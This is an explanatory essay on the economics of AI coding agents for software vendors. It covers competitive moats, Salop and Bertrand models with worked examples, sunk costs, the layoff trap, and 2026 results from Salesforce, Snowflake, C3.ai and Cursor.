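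Klein and Wieczorek don't extend this conclusion to all software. A company's system of record, the program that holds the official version of its accounts or customer data, is still hard to replace because somebody has to reconcile years of entries, check every program that depends on them and accept the risk of a bad audit. They expect tools that mostly read such records, like those that draft sales emails, to become interchangeable, and systems that settle payments to change little. They founded Mantix, which sells infrastructure for AI agents in companies, and their evidence so far is a few examples, such as swapping one search provider for another.

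People also have to learn the new program. Suppose a rival offers one of the scheduling firm's clients a saving of $1,000 a year, and an agent moves all the data for free. If each of the client's 50 users needs four hours to learn the new program, at $40 an hour, the move costs $8,000, or eight years of savings. This cost would largely disappear if the users told an agent what they wanted and never opened the program.

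The customer might then come to depend on whoever supplies the agent. Jacobides and Puntoni expect companies to compete for control of the software that directs agents, and for access to data and people's daily work. Klein and Wieczorek see a similar danger that private companies could come to control access through shared standards.

#### Brand

Customers facing many unknown products can choose a familiar name instead of checking each one. Total use of new apps has stayed flat, which fits this idea but could also mean that most of them are poor. The security holes in vinext, Cloudflare's low-cost copy of Next.js, give cautious buyers a reason to prefer an established product.

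Brand would matter less if agents chose tools only on price and performance. Immerman and Rodriguez argue that it would still matter because agents report to people who worry about being fired for a bad choice. Agents may also favour well-known tools because those appear most often in the public code that models learn from, and neither effect would help a good but unknown newcomer.

#### Proprietary data

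Agents make exclusive information more valuable because they can do more with it. Immerman and Rodriguez give the examples of Bloomberg's live market data and Abridge's millions of recorded conversations between doctors and patients. They think companies that only tidy up public data will lose out, because anyone can now do that.

*From the firm- to the application-level* (Castellacci, 2026) describes how, in 2025, the accountancy and consulting firm KPMG connected its records of past software migrations to an AI assistant that the software company SAP sells to anyone. The records included 200,000 pages of internal documentation, and staff had to decide which of three million documents were worth including. Coding errors then fell by half, and consultants reported saving about 90 minutes a day. Competitors can buy the same assistant, but they can't buy KPMG's records. KPMG's largest competitors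 presumably have similar records of their own, though, so the advantage may be mainly over smaller firms.

Others doubt that data protects a company for long. Wingate, Burns and Barney expect models to need less and less special data to learn a new task, so that rivals will easily collect enough. Forrester argues in *Is AI In Sales A Sustainable Competitive Advantage Or Just Table Stakes?* that old sales records mostly describe how a company used to sell. The age of the data matters less for KPMG, whose clients still have to move off old systems.

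A software vendor's advantage may not last if it depends on data that a client owns. Immerman and Rodriguez say nobody could quickly match Harvey, which sells AI to law firms, once it has learned how a particular firm works and how its partners like their memos. Klein and Wieczorek likewise think an AI product gains a lasting advantage from the emails and negotiations it handles. But the memos and emails belong to the client, who could give them to another vendor's agent. What the vendor learns across many clients is a safer advantage, if their contracts allow it to use their data this way.

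#### Regulatory approval

An agent can write software that follows the rules and draft the documents that auditors want, but it can't make an auditor or a regulator work faster. In one version of SOC 2, a security audit that many corporate buyers ask for, the auditor examines a vendor's controls over several months. Forrester thinks that vendors whose compliance rules have improved over thousands of installations are best able to defend themselves, and that vendors that mainly package a simple workflow are the most exposed.

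This moat protects all the approved vendors. If five payroll companies hold the same certificates, those certificates give none of them an advantage over the other four, and they can still compete on price.

#### Know-how with agents

Two companies can rent the same agent and get very different results, as factories did with electricity. Carr describes how many factories used an electric generator to turn their old shafts and pulleys, while better-managed ones put a motor in each machine and gained an important lead.

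McKinsey found something similar among banks, which increased their use of mobile apps between 2018 and 2022 without the leading banks pulling further ahead as a result. The gap widened where banks built digital tools and AI into everything a customer does with them. McKinsey sells advice on such changes, and better management at the leading banks may explain the wider gap.

Early electric factories lost their lead because later ones copied their arrangement. Know-how with agents could spread even faster. Teece noted that written knowledge is easier to pass on than knowledge people can only demonstrate. To get good work from an agent, a company has to write down its standards and procedures, and an employee who leaves can remember those instructions or take them. Agent suppliers can also build the best methods into their tools for every customer.

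### Staying ahead by moving first

A company could accept that each advantage is temporary and try to be first with every new model. Providers usually release a model to all their customers at once, so being first means being quicker than competitors to change how people work.

Suppose two new models come out each year, each cuts the scheduling firm's $1 million development bill by 20 per cent, and the rival starts using each one two months after the firm does. The firm saves about $17,000 a month while it is ahead, or about $67,000 a year, which is less than 1 per cent of its $10 million revenue.

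Being early also costs more. By Epoch AI's price estimates, a rival that waits three months pays about a third as much for the same quality. The magazine strategy+business summarises Carr's advice to most companies as "Spend less; follow, don't lead". But Carr was writing about an established technology, and a company that waits too long to adopt agents could lose customers for good.

Castellacci explains why such a lead keeps disappearing by sorting uses of AI according to whether the company bought or built the AI and whether the use is new to the whole market or only to that company.

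| | New only to the company | New to the market |
|---|---|---|
| Bought | Adoption | Co-invention |
| Built in-house | Internalisation | AI innovation |

KPMG's assistant is an example of co-invention, because KPMG bought the technology and found a new use for it. When competitors copy such a use, it becomes ordinary adoption. Companies that built their own AI face commoditisation, because they may as well buy an equivalent once a vendor sells one cheaply. Castellacci therefore expects companies to drift back towards ordinary adoption unless they keep finding new uses. Small companies should suffer most from copying, since the uses they can afford are the cheapest to imitate. Castellacci calls this account conjectural, and the paper doesn't test it.

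A temporary lead is worth more if the company can turn it into something that lasts. If being two months early wins the scheduling firm 50 extra clients who each stay for five years, they bring in $2 million after direct costs. But if agents make it almost free to switch vendors, the rival can win many of those clients back as soon as it catches up, and being early is worth little more than the $67,000.

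### Older advantages that AI enlarges

One way to test whether a company's advantage comes from AI is to imagine that every competitor gets the same model on the same day and uses it equally well. An advantage that would disappear came from AI, but if it would remain, as KPMG's would over a firm with no archive, AI has only made an older advantage more useful.

In a 2024 article excerpted by the BCG Henderson Institute, the Boston Consulting Group's think tank, Barney and Martin Reeves conclude that generative AI is more likely to remove a competitive advantage than to create one. But it may increase the value of an advantage that rivals can't reproduce with AI. By this reasoning, a consultancy known for its fast programmers is in danger, because its clients can now rent fast programming. One known for its judgement about hospital regulations could gain by having its experts use agents to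 serve more hospitals.

The same rule applies to a large customer base. Suppose a new feature costs $200,000 to develop and would let the scheduling firm charge each client an extra $50 a year. With 1,000 clients, the firm recovers the cost in four years. The rival with 100 clients would need 40 years, so it doesn't try. If agents cut the cost to $20,000, the larger firm recovers it in about five months and the rival in four years. Both firms rent the same agent, but the larger one earns ten times as much from the feature, unless competition forces it to include the feature for free.

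## How would competition turn lower costs into lower profits?

The scheduling firm profits from its cheap new feature only while no competitor forces it to give the feature away. In simple economic models, whether competitors can do that depends mainly on how alike the products are and how much it costs to enter the market.

### Identical products

The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand described the harshest case in 1883. Two firms sell the same thing, and every customer buys from the cheaper one. Suppose both charge $10,000 a year per client and spend $2,000 a year serving each one. Either firm can drop its price to $9,999 and take the whole market, so the other drops to $9,998. Both have reason to keep cutting until the price reaches $2,000, the marginal cost, below which they would lose money on every client.

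Now suppose AI answers most support questions and cuts the cost of serving a client to $1,200. If both firms make this saving, the same undercutting takes the price down to $1,200, and customers get the whole $800 saving. If only one firm makes it, that firm can charge $1,999 and earn $799 per client, because its rival can't match that price without a loss. It keeps that profit until the rival finds the same saving.

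Coding agents mostly cut the cost of development, which is a fixed cost. A firm deciding whether to lower its price to win one more client compares the price with the $2,000 that client will cost, not with what it spent on development, so in Bertrand's model cheaper development doesn't change the price. The model also implies that neither firm earns back its development costs, so a company that foresaw this would stay out of the market. To see how cheaper code affects prices, we need a model in which products differ and firms decide whether to enter.

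### Customers on a circle

Steven Salop published such a model in 1979. Applied to scheduling software, it places clients around a circle, with hospitals next to clinics, then care homes, hotels and restaurants. Each firm's program suits one point on the circle perfectly. A client further away can still use it, but the poor fit costs them t dollars times the distance, where the circle has a circumference of 1. A high t means clients have strong preferences.

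Ellison (2014), in *Economics and E-Commerce*, a set of MIT lecture notes, derives the result step by step. With N firms at equal distances, neighbours are 1/N apart. If one firm charges p and its neighbours charge q, a client at distance x finds the two equally good when

p + tx = q + t(1/N − x).

Solving for x gives (q − p + t/N) ÷ 2t. The firm wins every client within that distance on either side, so with L clients around the circle it gets L(q − p + t/N) ÷ t of them, and each dollar it cuts from its price brings in L/t more. The firm picks the price that maximizes its profit. Since all the firms face the same choice, they all end up charging t/N above marginal cost.

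Each firm then has L/N clients and earns tL/N² before its fixed cost F. New firms keep entering until that sum only just covers F, which gives

number of firms = √(tL/F), markup = √(tF/L).

The table shows an invented market with 10,000 clients, where t is $1,000. F is a firm's yearly cost of keeping a product on the market.

| Fixed cost per firm | Firms | Markup per client | Clients per firm | Fixed costs of all firms |
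|---|---|---|---|---|
| $400,000 | 5 | $200 | 2,000 | $2 million |
| $100,000 | 10 | $100 | 1,000 | $1 million |
| $25,000 | 20 | $50 | 500 | $500,000 |

When the fixed cost falls 16-fold, the market supports four times as many firms and the markup drops to a quarter. Clients pay $1.5 million less in total, which equals the industry's savings. The nearest product is also closer to what each client wants on average, so the average client's cost of poor fit falls from $50 to $12.50.

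In every row, firms enter until profit after fixed costs is zero, apart from a normal return on the money invested, whatever development costs. The model predicts losses for companies that paid the old price for their product and now have to compete with newcomers that paid less. It doesn't predict that a software company founded today will earn less than one founded ten years ago. A firm that had just spent $400,000, expecting four rivals, would get back only $25,000 that year if 15 more entered at once.

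Because the markup varies with the square root of fixed costs, F, it falls proportionally less than they do. A 90 per cent cut in fixed costs lowers the markup by 68 per cent. For large systems, the evidence supports a cut of 20 to 30 per cent when agents only write and test the code, which would lower the markup by 11 to 16 per cent. F also includes salespeople, certificates and everything else a firm needs before it can compete, much of which agents have not made cheaper.

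The last column also matters for jobs. Each time F falls by three-quarters, the number of products doubles and the industry's total spending on them halves. The formula for developers' jobs gives the same result when the elasticity of demand is 0.5. In Salop's model, each client buys one program whatever it costs, so cheaper development brings in no new clients. Jobs could do much better in a market that is still growing.

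That assumption matters less for prices. In *Markups and Entry in a Circular Hotelling Model*, Barro (2024) let customers buy more when the price falls, but the markup still depended on the spacing between firms and the cost of distance, not on the elasticity of demand. Firms set their prices based on the customers halfway to the next firm, who will leave altogether if the price is too high.

The assumption that clients know about every product on the circle is more doubtful. Total use of new apps has stayed flat while their number has multiplied, and a program that clients haven't heard of doesn't force its competitors to lower their prices.

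### If preferences weaken

AI could change t as well as F. Clients would care less about fit, which would lower t, if an agent could adapt any program to them or if vendors' products converged, as Daly expects. With F at $100,000, a fall in t from $1,000 to $250 cuts the number of firms from 10 to 5 and the markup from $100 to $50. Ellison notes that competition approaches Bertrand's as t approaches zero. Firms can therefore earn very little even in a market with few of them.

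Clients may also let agents shop for them. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025), a survey of open questions for economists, suggests that AI buyers with lower search costs could make competition fiercer. But it also reviews experiments in which independent pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level, and evidence of this from German petrol stations, which began using such algorithms in 2017. If software vendors let agents set prices, their markups may fall less than Salop's formula predicts, even with many firms in the market.

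### Spending the savings on marketing

In Salop's model, a firm whose development costs fall spends less. In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), John Sutton considered what happens when firms spend the savings on winning customers instead. He studied twenty food and drink markets in six countries.

A sunk cost is money a firm can't get back if it leaves the market. Some sunk costs are exogenous, meaning that technology sets them, such as the price of the smallest workable factory. If firms face only these, a growing market makes room for more and more firms. Other sunk costs are endogenous, meaning that firms choose how much to spend, such as advertising or research that makes customers willing to pay more. A bigger market gives each firm more to gain from outspending its rivals on these, so the cost of competing rises with the market and a few firms stay large.

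In the market with 20 firms, each spending $25,000, one firm might add $375,000 for advertising and salespeople and start taking clients from the others, who would have to match that spending or leave. If $400,000 becomes the cost of staying in business, the formula again gives five firms and a $200 markup. Clients lose the price cut, though they may get a better product. The firms still make only a normal return, because the money they used to pay developers now goes to advertising and salespeople.

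The evidence from other industries mostly supports Sutton. Robinson and Chiang (1996), in *Are Sutton's Predictions Robust?*, compared markets with the two types of cost and found that his main predictions held. The minimum level of concentration was higher where firms competed through advertising and research, and it fell more slowly as the market grew. The closest test to software is online bookselling. Latcovich and Smith (2001), in *Pricing, Sunk Costs, and Market Structure Online*, found that customers responded to advertising and spending on websites rather than to low prices, even though every shop sold identical goods and customers could compare prices in seconds. Bertrand's model should be most likely to hold under those conditions.

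Buyers of business software also struggle to judge quality before they buy, so vendors have reason to spend heavily on reassuring them. This could change if customers' agents chose the software, since an agent could test ten products and ignore the advertising. Vendors would then spend more of that money on the product itself, but product spending is also an endogenous sunk cost and would tend to keep the market concentrated.

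### Could agents favour very large firms?

Economists have asked since the 1930s why one giant company doesn't make everything. Part of the usual answer is that people are hard to coordinate because they communicate slowly, can't always explain what they know, and may slack off when nobody is watching. Hadfield and Koh point out that these are human limits. Agents can exchange information almost instantly, and their designers can try to make them work without supervision.

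Hadfield and Koh describe two ways in which AI agents could enlarge firms. A company can use the records its agents produce as they work to train better agents, then copy the improvement across the whole business, so each additional unit becomes cheaper as it produces more. Agents could also let a company run many unrelated businesses without the usual bureaucracy. Hadfield and Koh cite a model in which the economy switches quite suddenly, once coordination costs fall far enough, from many specialised firms to a few that operate in many industries. They add that large firms don't always have market power, and that market power doesn't always hurt customers.

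The argument about training records is weaker for ordinary software companies, which rent their agents. If the model provider trains on the records, all its customers benefit. A company would need its own model, or at least an open one it can retrain, to keep the improvement for itself.

Klein and Wieczorek expect agents to help small specialists instead. Agents make it easier both to manage work inside a company and to buy it from outside. If suppliers all connect through one shared standard, a client can give each task to whichever small firm does it best. Klein and Wieczorek say this arrangement will last only if the cost of checking a job grows more slowly than the number of suppliers involved. When a job passes through ten suppliers and the result is wrong, somebody has to find out which one caused the fault. If that gets too expensive, clients will go back to a single large vendor that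 is responsible for the whole job. Nobody has yet measured whether agents cut the cost of managing work inside a company faster than the cost of buying it from outside, so it is unclear whether they will favor large vendors or small specialists.

Inference costs could favour larger firms more directly, because vendors with more clients may get cheaper tokens. Gu and Wenzel (2026), in *Product differentiation, economies of scale and entry*, add this to Salop's model by letting the cost of serving each client fall by g dollars for every client the firm has. The results become

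number of firms = √(L(t − gL)/F), markup = √(F(t − gL)/L).

With g at 5 cents and the other numbers as in the last row of the table, the market supports 14 firms instead of 20, and the markup falls from $50 to about $35. Scale economies reduce the number of firms but don't make the remaining ones richer, because losing a client now raises the cost of serving all the others, so every firm competes harder on price. But the model assumes that all firms are the same size, so it leaves out the case of one large firm with cheap tokens and many small rivals that pay full price. That large firm could keep part of its cost advantage as profit.

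Gu and Wenzel also show that free entry can bring too many firms into a market. In Salop's original model, twice as many firms enter as would be best for firms and customers together, because a newcomer counts the clients it takes from other firms as a gain. In the last row of the table, 10 firms would serve the market better than 20, even allowing for the poorer fit between firms and clients. When unit costs fall with scale, the excess entry is usually larger, because each newcomer also leaves the other firms with fewer clients and so higher unit costs.

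### Software firms as one another's main threat

Salop does not specify where new competitors come from. In *Microsoft and Software Survival*, published by Stratechery in February 2026, the technology analyst Ben Thompson argues that the most dangerous ones are existing software companies. He doubts that most customers will write their own programs, for much the same reasons as Klotz, and expects software companies to use coding agents the most. But their rivals will have the same agents, so being able to write almost unlimited software gives no company an edge.

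Thompson compares software companies with newspapers. The internet let every newspaper reach the whole world for almost nothing, but it did the same for anyone with a blog. Cheaper distribution looked like a great opportunity for each publisher, but the added competition was disastrous for publishers as a group. By 2014, newspapers' advertising revenue, after inflation, had fallen back to its 1950s level.

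Software companies have each specialised in one function, such as payroll, scheduling or expenses. Thompson expects them to start moving into one another's markets. Their customers need the money for tokens and aren't eager to buy more software, so a vendor that wants to grow has to take over a neighbouring function and charge more for the larger package. The model providers would be the "arms dealers", supplying the competing vendors.

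Salop's formula helps explain why companies in neighbouring markets are such a threat. Suppose it costs $100,000 to write a scheduling program and $300,000 to hire salespeople and win customers' trust. If agents cut the cost of the code by 90 per cent, a startup's entry cost falls by less than a quarter, from $400,000 to $310,000. A payroll company that already has the salespeople and clients needs only the code, so its entry cost falls from $100,000 to $10,000. It may even include scheduling for free to make its payroll clients less likely to leave. The scheduling firm can add payroll in return, leaving both with a bigger product for about the same revenue.

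Thompson thinks Microsoft is under particular pressure to take over more business functions, because it charges per user and its customers may soon employ fewer people. Doing so would let it charge more for each user and give its agents more to work with, and other vendors would find it harder to refuse to connect to those agents. The company is already spending heavily. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, told investors that Azure, its cloud business, would have grown by more than 40 per cent if it had received all the AI chips that came online in the first half of Microsoft's financial year. Many of them went to Microsoft's own AI products and research instead. This is the kind of escalating investment Sutton described, and few companies can match it.

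The outlook is probably better than the newspaper comparison suggests. A company takes a risk when it changes its payroll system, whereas a reader can switch websites in a second. Newspapers also lost much of their advertising to Google, an outsider that organised what others published. The closer equivalent in software would be a company whose agent works across all of a customer's programs, and Thompson lists Microsoft among those trying to build one.

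### Why every firm joins in

No vendor would stick to an agreement to ignore agents, even though such an agreement might seem worthwhile if cheaper software ends up helping customers rather than vendors. A version of the model that Ellison also works through, with two firms at opposite ends of a line, can show why. Suppose the firms split 10,000 clients evenly and each earns $1,000 per client above its costs, or $5 million a year. Agents would cost each firm $400,000 a year and cut the cost of serving a client by $150.

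If only one firm uses agents, its best choice is to lower its price by $100 and keep $50 of the saving. Its rival cuts its price by $50 to lose fewer clients. The firm with agents then has 5,250 clients and makes $1,050 on each, while the rival has 4,750 and makes $950 on each. If both use agents, each lowers its price by the full $150. The table shows one firm's yearly profit after paying for any agents.

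| | Rival doesn't use agents | Rival uses agents |
|---|---|---|
| Firm doesn't use agents | $5.00 million | $4.51 million |
| Firm uses agents | $5.11 million | $4.60 million |

Each firm earns more by using agents, whatever its rival does. So both use them and earn $4.6 million each, instead of the $5 million they would each earn if neither did. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to hold back wouldn't help, because each firm would gain by breaking it. Clients save $1.5 million a year.

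Each firm loses only what it pays for its agents, which could be very little. If agents cost more than about $490,000, a firm would do better not to use them, even if its rival did. In this example, competition over the saving can reduce profits by up to a tenth, but it can't eliminate them unless new firms enter too.

### The layoff trap

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) describes another way firms could harm one another. Workers are also customers, so a firm that replaces its staff with AI reduces sales across its whole industry. The firm keeps all the savings on wages but bears only its own share of the lost sales.

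In one model, N identical firms each decide what share of their jobs to automate. Replacing a worker saves the firm s but costs the industry ℓ in lost sales, and the firm bears only ℓ/N of that loss. Each further job is harder to automate, and k measures how quickly the difficulty grows. Each firm therefore automates a share (s − ℓ/N)/k of its jobs, but the firms' combined profit would be highest at the smaller share (s − ℓ)/k.

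In one of the paper's examples, seven firms pay $100 for a task that AI can do for $30, so s is $70. Workers spend half their income on the industry's products, and those who lose their jobs replace 30 per cent of their lost pay. Each lost job therefore removes $35 of spending, but the firm that cut the job loses only $5 of that. With k at $100, every firm automates 65 per cent of its jobs, though they would all be better off if each automated 35 per cent.

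Even then, owners don't end up poorer than before AI. For each $100 of the original wage bill, their profit rises by about $6.10 at the lower rate and $1.60 at the higher one. With a very large number of firms, the gain disappears. Owners end up poorer only under harsher assumptions, such as when all jobs are equally easy to automate and automating each one removes more spending than it saves in costs.

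Taken literally, the model fits software badly, because laid-off developers don't spend half their income on software. If workers spent 2 per cent of their pay on the industry's products, firms in the same example would automate only about one percentage point too much. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that looking at a single industry understates the problem, because layoffs in one reduce spending in all the others. That is reasonable, but it means the trap occurs only if many industries lay off large numbers of people at about the same time. Both researchers accept that nothing on that scale has happened yet.

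Software vendors do have a version of this problem, because they sell software by the seat. Suppose a vendor sells an agent that lets a client cut 20 support jobs, and each of those workers had a seat with that vendor and with nine others. The first vendor loses 20 seats, and the other nine lose 180 between them. It would probably sell the agent anyway, and so would each of the others.

The result also depends on what happens to the people who lose their jobs. If they found better-paid work, spending would rise, and firms in the model would automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think this is unlikely because studies of past layoffs have found large and lasting losses of earnings.

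They also find that more productive AI makes the problem worse. Each firm hopes to use it to take customers from the others, but when they all automate, none gains market share. This finding assumes that customers spend a fixed sum on the industry's products, whatever the price. Bessen's history of software suggests that spending has grown as software got cheaper, and in such a market better AI could raise every firm's sales.

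Of the remedies tested, only a tax on each automated task fully corrects the incentive. In the example, the tax would be $30, the part of the lost sales that falls on the other six firms. A universal basic income would help the people laid off, but firms would automate just as much because the payment wouldn't depend on their decisions.

### How much do innovators usually keep?

In 2004 the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators in the American economy had kept about 2.2 per cent of the total value that their innovations had created for society since the Second World War. Nearly all the rest went to customers through lower prices and better products.

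Nordhaus used the internet boom of the late 1990s to show what happens when investors expect companies to keep much more of the gains than this. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* recounts that shares in "new economy" companies rose by about $6 trillion between 1995 and 2000. He calculated that, to justify this rise, productivity growth in the sector would have had to jump from 5 to 15 per cent a year, and the companies would have had to keep about 90 per cent of the resulting gains. Even with that jump in productivity growth, if they had kept 2.2 per cent and the value of their shares had changed in proportion, the rise would have been nearer $150 billion.

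The 2.2 per cent is an average across nearly all of the economy over more than half a century. Some companies with strong patents or loyal customers kept far more, and software companies with gross margins of 70 to 90 per cent have probably been among them. They therefore have more profit to lose than most if agents bring new competitors into their markets. Companies that sell the agents face the same problem, since rivals soon match each new model.

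## What has happened to prices and profits so far?

Software share prices fell early in 2026, before any large vendor had reported the collapse in profits that investors feared. On 30 January Anthropic released 11 free plugins for Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. Within a week, a fund that holds American software shares stood 32 per cent below its peak the previous September, and the sector had lost about $2 trillion in market value, according to *The SaaSpocalypse Paradox* (Dubach, 2026). Citrini's scenario appeared three weeks later, and the market dipped again.

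The plugins can't have cost vendors many sales that week, because they ran only in a test version for Mac computers. Part of the 32 per cent fall also came before their release. Investors were probably alarmed that a model maker had begun to offer tools for the same work as the vendors' products.

### Why shares can fall while profits rise

A share price depends on the profits that investors expect over many years. Suppose the invented scheduling firm earns $8 million a year. Investors who want a 10 per cent return and expect those profits to last forever would pay $80 million for it. If they come to believe the profits will stop after 12 years, they would pay about $54.5 million, or 32 per cent less, even though the firm still earns as much as before.

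Investors would pay about the same if they still expected the profits to last forever but now wanted a return of 14.7 per cent. The fall in software shares could therefore mean that investors expect AI to end the industry's profits in the late 2030s, or only that they became more nervous. Dubach lists several reasons for nervousness at the time, including tariffs and the risk of a recession, and adds that some funds had to sell whatever the price. Software companies' combined earnings were growing by 17 per cent, which Dubach takes as a sign that investors overreacted, but this year's earnings don't show whether profits will last through the next decade.

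Dubach also repeats a puzzle raised by Vivek Arya, an analyst at Bank of America. Investors were selling shares in the big cloud companies because AI might not repay its cost, and selling software shares because AI would replace software. Dubach says the two fears can't both be right, but they could be if AI suppliers competed so hard that customers got nearly all the benefit. AI could then ruin software vendors' margins while its own suppliers earned little from it.

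MarketWatch's *Salesforce earnings will give a status check* (2026) reports that investors' worries about AI replacing subscription software fluctuated over the year. It quotes an analyst who says investors began the year thinking AI threatened cybersecurity companies and now think businesses need those companies' products to adopt AI safely. Salesforce's shares were still down about 27 per cent for the year at the start of December.

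### Three results on one evening

*AI软件股冰火两重天，华尔街担忧SaaS被颠覆* (刘, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, compares the results that Salesforce and two other software companies published on 2 December for the quarter to 31 October. All three companies have bet heavily on AI.

| | Salesforce | Snowflake | C3.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main product | Customer-management software | Data storage and analysis | AI applications for companies |
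| Main way of charging | By the seat | By use | By subscription |
| Revenue in the quarter | $11.63 billion | $1.74 billion | $53.2 million |
| Change on a year earlier | +13% | +43% | −29% |
| Shares after the results | Fell over 10% | Rose over 10% at one point | Fell 16% |

Salesforce's revenue was a record, but $470 million of it came from Informatica, a data company it had bought. Without Informatica, revenue grew by about 9 per cent. Xinhua's *Salesforce reports record Q3 revenue despite falling net income* (2026) gives an operating margin of 22.8 per cent, up from 21.3, so operating profit rose by about a fifth. Free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment, fell by 33 per cent. These results don't look like those of a company that is losing its customers or has lost its profits to competition.

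Salesforce's shares fell because of its forecast. It expects growth of 8 to 10 per cent in the next quarter, less than analysts had hoped for. It also expects growth in the revenue customers have already agreed to pay over the next 12 months to slow from 14 per cent to 9, partly because its purchase of Informatica will no longer raise the year-on-year figure. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, called seats "durable" and said that customers were signing longer contracts (Wheatley, 2026, *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter*). Longer contracts protect revenue for now, but dissatisfied customers can still leave or demand a discount when those contracts end.

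Salesforce has stopped reporting how much revenue it earns from Agentforce, its platform for AI agents. It had published the figure for four quarters, and it had passed $1.5 billion a year, about 3 per cent of the company's expected revenue. In December it reported instead that its agents had completed 7.2 billion tasks in the quarter, up from 4 billion, according to Faisal (2026), in *Salesforce Stops Reporting AI Revenue After Four Quarters*. The number of tasks could rise this fast while revenue barely grew if Salesforce charged little for them.

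Salesforce has also been buying companies in neighbouring markets. It has bought Fin, which automates customer service, for $3.6 billion, and agreed to buy the marketing firm Braze for about $5.6 billion and Cresta, another customer service firm, for $2.7 billion. Ben Thompson predicted that software companies would enter one another's markets in this way. But Salesforce is paying almost $12 billion for these firms, so it evidently doesn't think its developers could simply copy their products with agents.

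Snowflake did much better. Existing customers spent 29 per cent more than a year earlier, and nearly a third of customers now use its coding agent. But the AI services cost more to run than its older ones, and gross margin on its products fell from 76 to 72.6 per cent. Gross profit still grew by about 38 per cent because revenue grew so fast. Managers told investors that winning users for the AI products comes before gross margin, according to 金融界's *Snowflake(SNOW.US)Q3电话会* (2026). Snowflake also raised its forecast for operating margin to 15 per cent while lowering its forecast for gross margin, according to EconoTimes' *Snowflake Raises Fiscal 2027 Product-Revenue Guidance to $6.232 Billion* (2026), so it must expect other costs, such as salaries and marketing, to grow more slowly than revenue.

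C3.ai comes closest to what pessimists predicted. It sold AI applications to companies long before coding agents existed, but companies can now make many of these themselves. Its main product is now C3 Code, which builds, tests and launches a business application from a plain description. Reuters' *C3.ai withdraws full-year forecast* (2026) reports that the company no longer sells its older platform and applications separately, and that it has withdrawn its forecast for the year because the change makes results hard to predict. But C3.ai's revenue is less than half of one per cent of Salesforce's, and a company that small can shrink for many reasons besides AI.

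The Information's *Why Snowflake Is Winning the AI Trade and Salesforce Isn’t* attributes the difference between the two companies to the business models they started with. A client automatically pays Snowflake more when its agents run more queries, but may pay Salesforce less if those agents let it employ fewer salespeople.

### Charging for work instead of workers

Vendors that charge by the seat are looking for other things to charge for. Microsoft executive Rajesh Jha has suggested charging for agents' seats too, since each agent would need a login and an inbox, as an employee does. In TechSpot's example, ten people who each manage five agents would need 50 more licences. Nenad Milicevic of the consultancy AlixPartners doubts that customers would accept this. A vendor that charged heavily for agents could lose customers to rivals with easier terms.

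Salesforce and others have started to charge for each conversation or action that an agent completes. Some vendors want to charge for results. Charging in these ways brings in money even if the client has no staff left who need a seat, but it changes the vendor's costs as well as its income.

Suppose one of the scheduling firm's clients uses an agent to handle shift changes and cuts its users from 50 to 30. At $200 a seat, its yearly bill falls from $10,000 to $6,000. Serving the client still costs $2,000, so the firm's gross profit halves, from $8,000 to $4,000. The firm now also charges 50 cents for every shift change its agent makes and pays 20 cents for inference, so it needs about 13,300 changes a year to bring gross profit back to $8,000. At that volume the client pays $12,650, and the firm's gross margin is 63 per cent instead of 80. If the client makes only 5,000 changes, gross profit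 is $5,500.

The firm also takes on a new risk, because an agent that needs three attempts at a shift change costs three times as much to run, and the client still pays 50 cents. The Boston Consulting Group, cited by 刘, advises that software companies can accept gross margins of 50 to 60 per cent when they launch AI products, though some products that rely on the most advanced models may never reach the usual 80 to 90 per cent. It thinks a mix of seat and usage charges will suit most valuable AI products better than charging purely for results.

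### Have software prices fallen?

There is little sign yet that established vendors have cut their prices. Gartner forecast that software spending would grow by 14.7 per cent in 2026. Dubach cites an analysis of that forecast by SaaStr, a community for software founders, which attributes about 9 of the 14.7 percentage points to higher prices for existing products. This is one group's reading of a forecast, and it would miss private discounts. But price rises would be unlikely to account for most of the growth if an industry-wide price war had already begun.

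Forecasters predict much bigger changes than have happened so far, but they disagree. In July Gartner estimated that agents would put up to $234 billion of spending on business applications at risk by 2030, about 20 per cent of the total. AlixPartners says up to $500 billion could be at risk "over time". Goldman Sachs expects the market for application software to grow by 13 per cent a year to $780 billion in 2030, and agents to make up more than 60 per cent of it.

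These forecasts are hard to combine. If $234 billion is a fifth of the market, Gartner expects a total of about $1.2 trillion, 50% more than Goldman Sachs does, so the two must be counting different things. Revenue at risk also isn't necessarily lost. A vendor that replaced $1 million of at-risk seat revenue with $1 million of usage charges would lose no revenue, though it might earn less profit. George Brocklehurst, who leads this work at Gartner, expects SaaS to survive in a different form.

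In the most optimistic forecast, Alex Rampell of Andreessen Horowitz argues that software which finishes a job can compete for the roughly $6 trillion spent on white-collar services, instead of the $350 billion that companies spend on software. The $6 trillion figure measures how much work there is to sell, and competition would decide how much of the price a vendor could keep as profit.

### Cursor and its supplier

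Companies built around agents have grown very fast, but they depend on the firms whose models they rent. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, had annualised revenue of $1 billion in November 2025. Sacra, which researches private companies, estimates that this had reached $4 billion by May 2026. In the quarter to January, however, Cursor spent $1.23 to deliver each dollar of revenue, a gross margin of minus 23 per cent, according to The Information.

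The Information also reports that some AI startups record part of their inference cost as marketing, which raises their reported gross margins without changing their total losses. Their published margins may therefore be too high, and comparisons between startups can be misleading.

Part of Cursor's trouble came from flat subscriptions. When the company was much smaller, the startup newsletter Newcomer reported that a minority of individual developers ran up huge bills, which Cursor had to pay to Anthropic. Suppose ten developers each pay $20 a month, and Cursor spends $5 on tokens for a light user and $100 for a heavy one. With one heavy user, Cursor takes in $200 and spends $145. With two, it spends $240 and its gross margin is minus 20 per cent. Cursor earned better margins from corporate customers, who paid for usage as well as seats.

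Anthropic is in a stronger position when it sells its own coding agent. In the first half of 2026 it spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and earned $16.28 billion, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, so serving customers cost about 15 per cent of revenue. At that rate, tokens that it sells for $240 cost it about $36 to produce. It could sell the same ten subscriptions at $20 each and have $164 left, while Cursor would lose $40. The 15 per cent is an average over all Anthropic's products, and Cursor may have had a discount, so the real gap was probably smaller.

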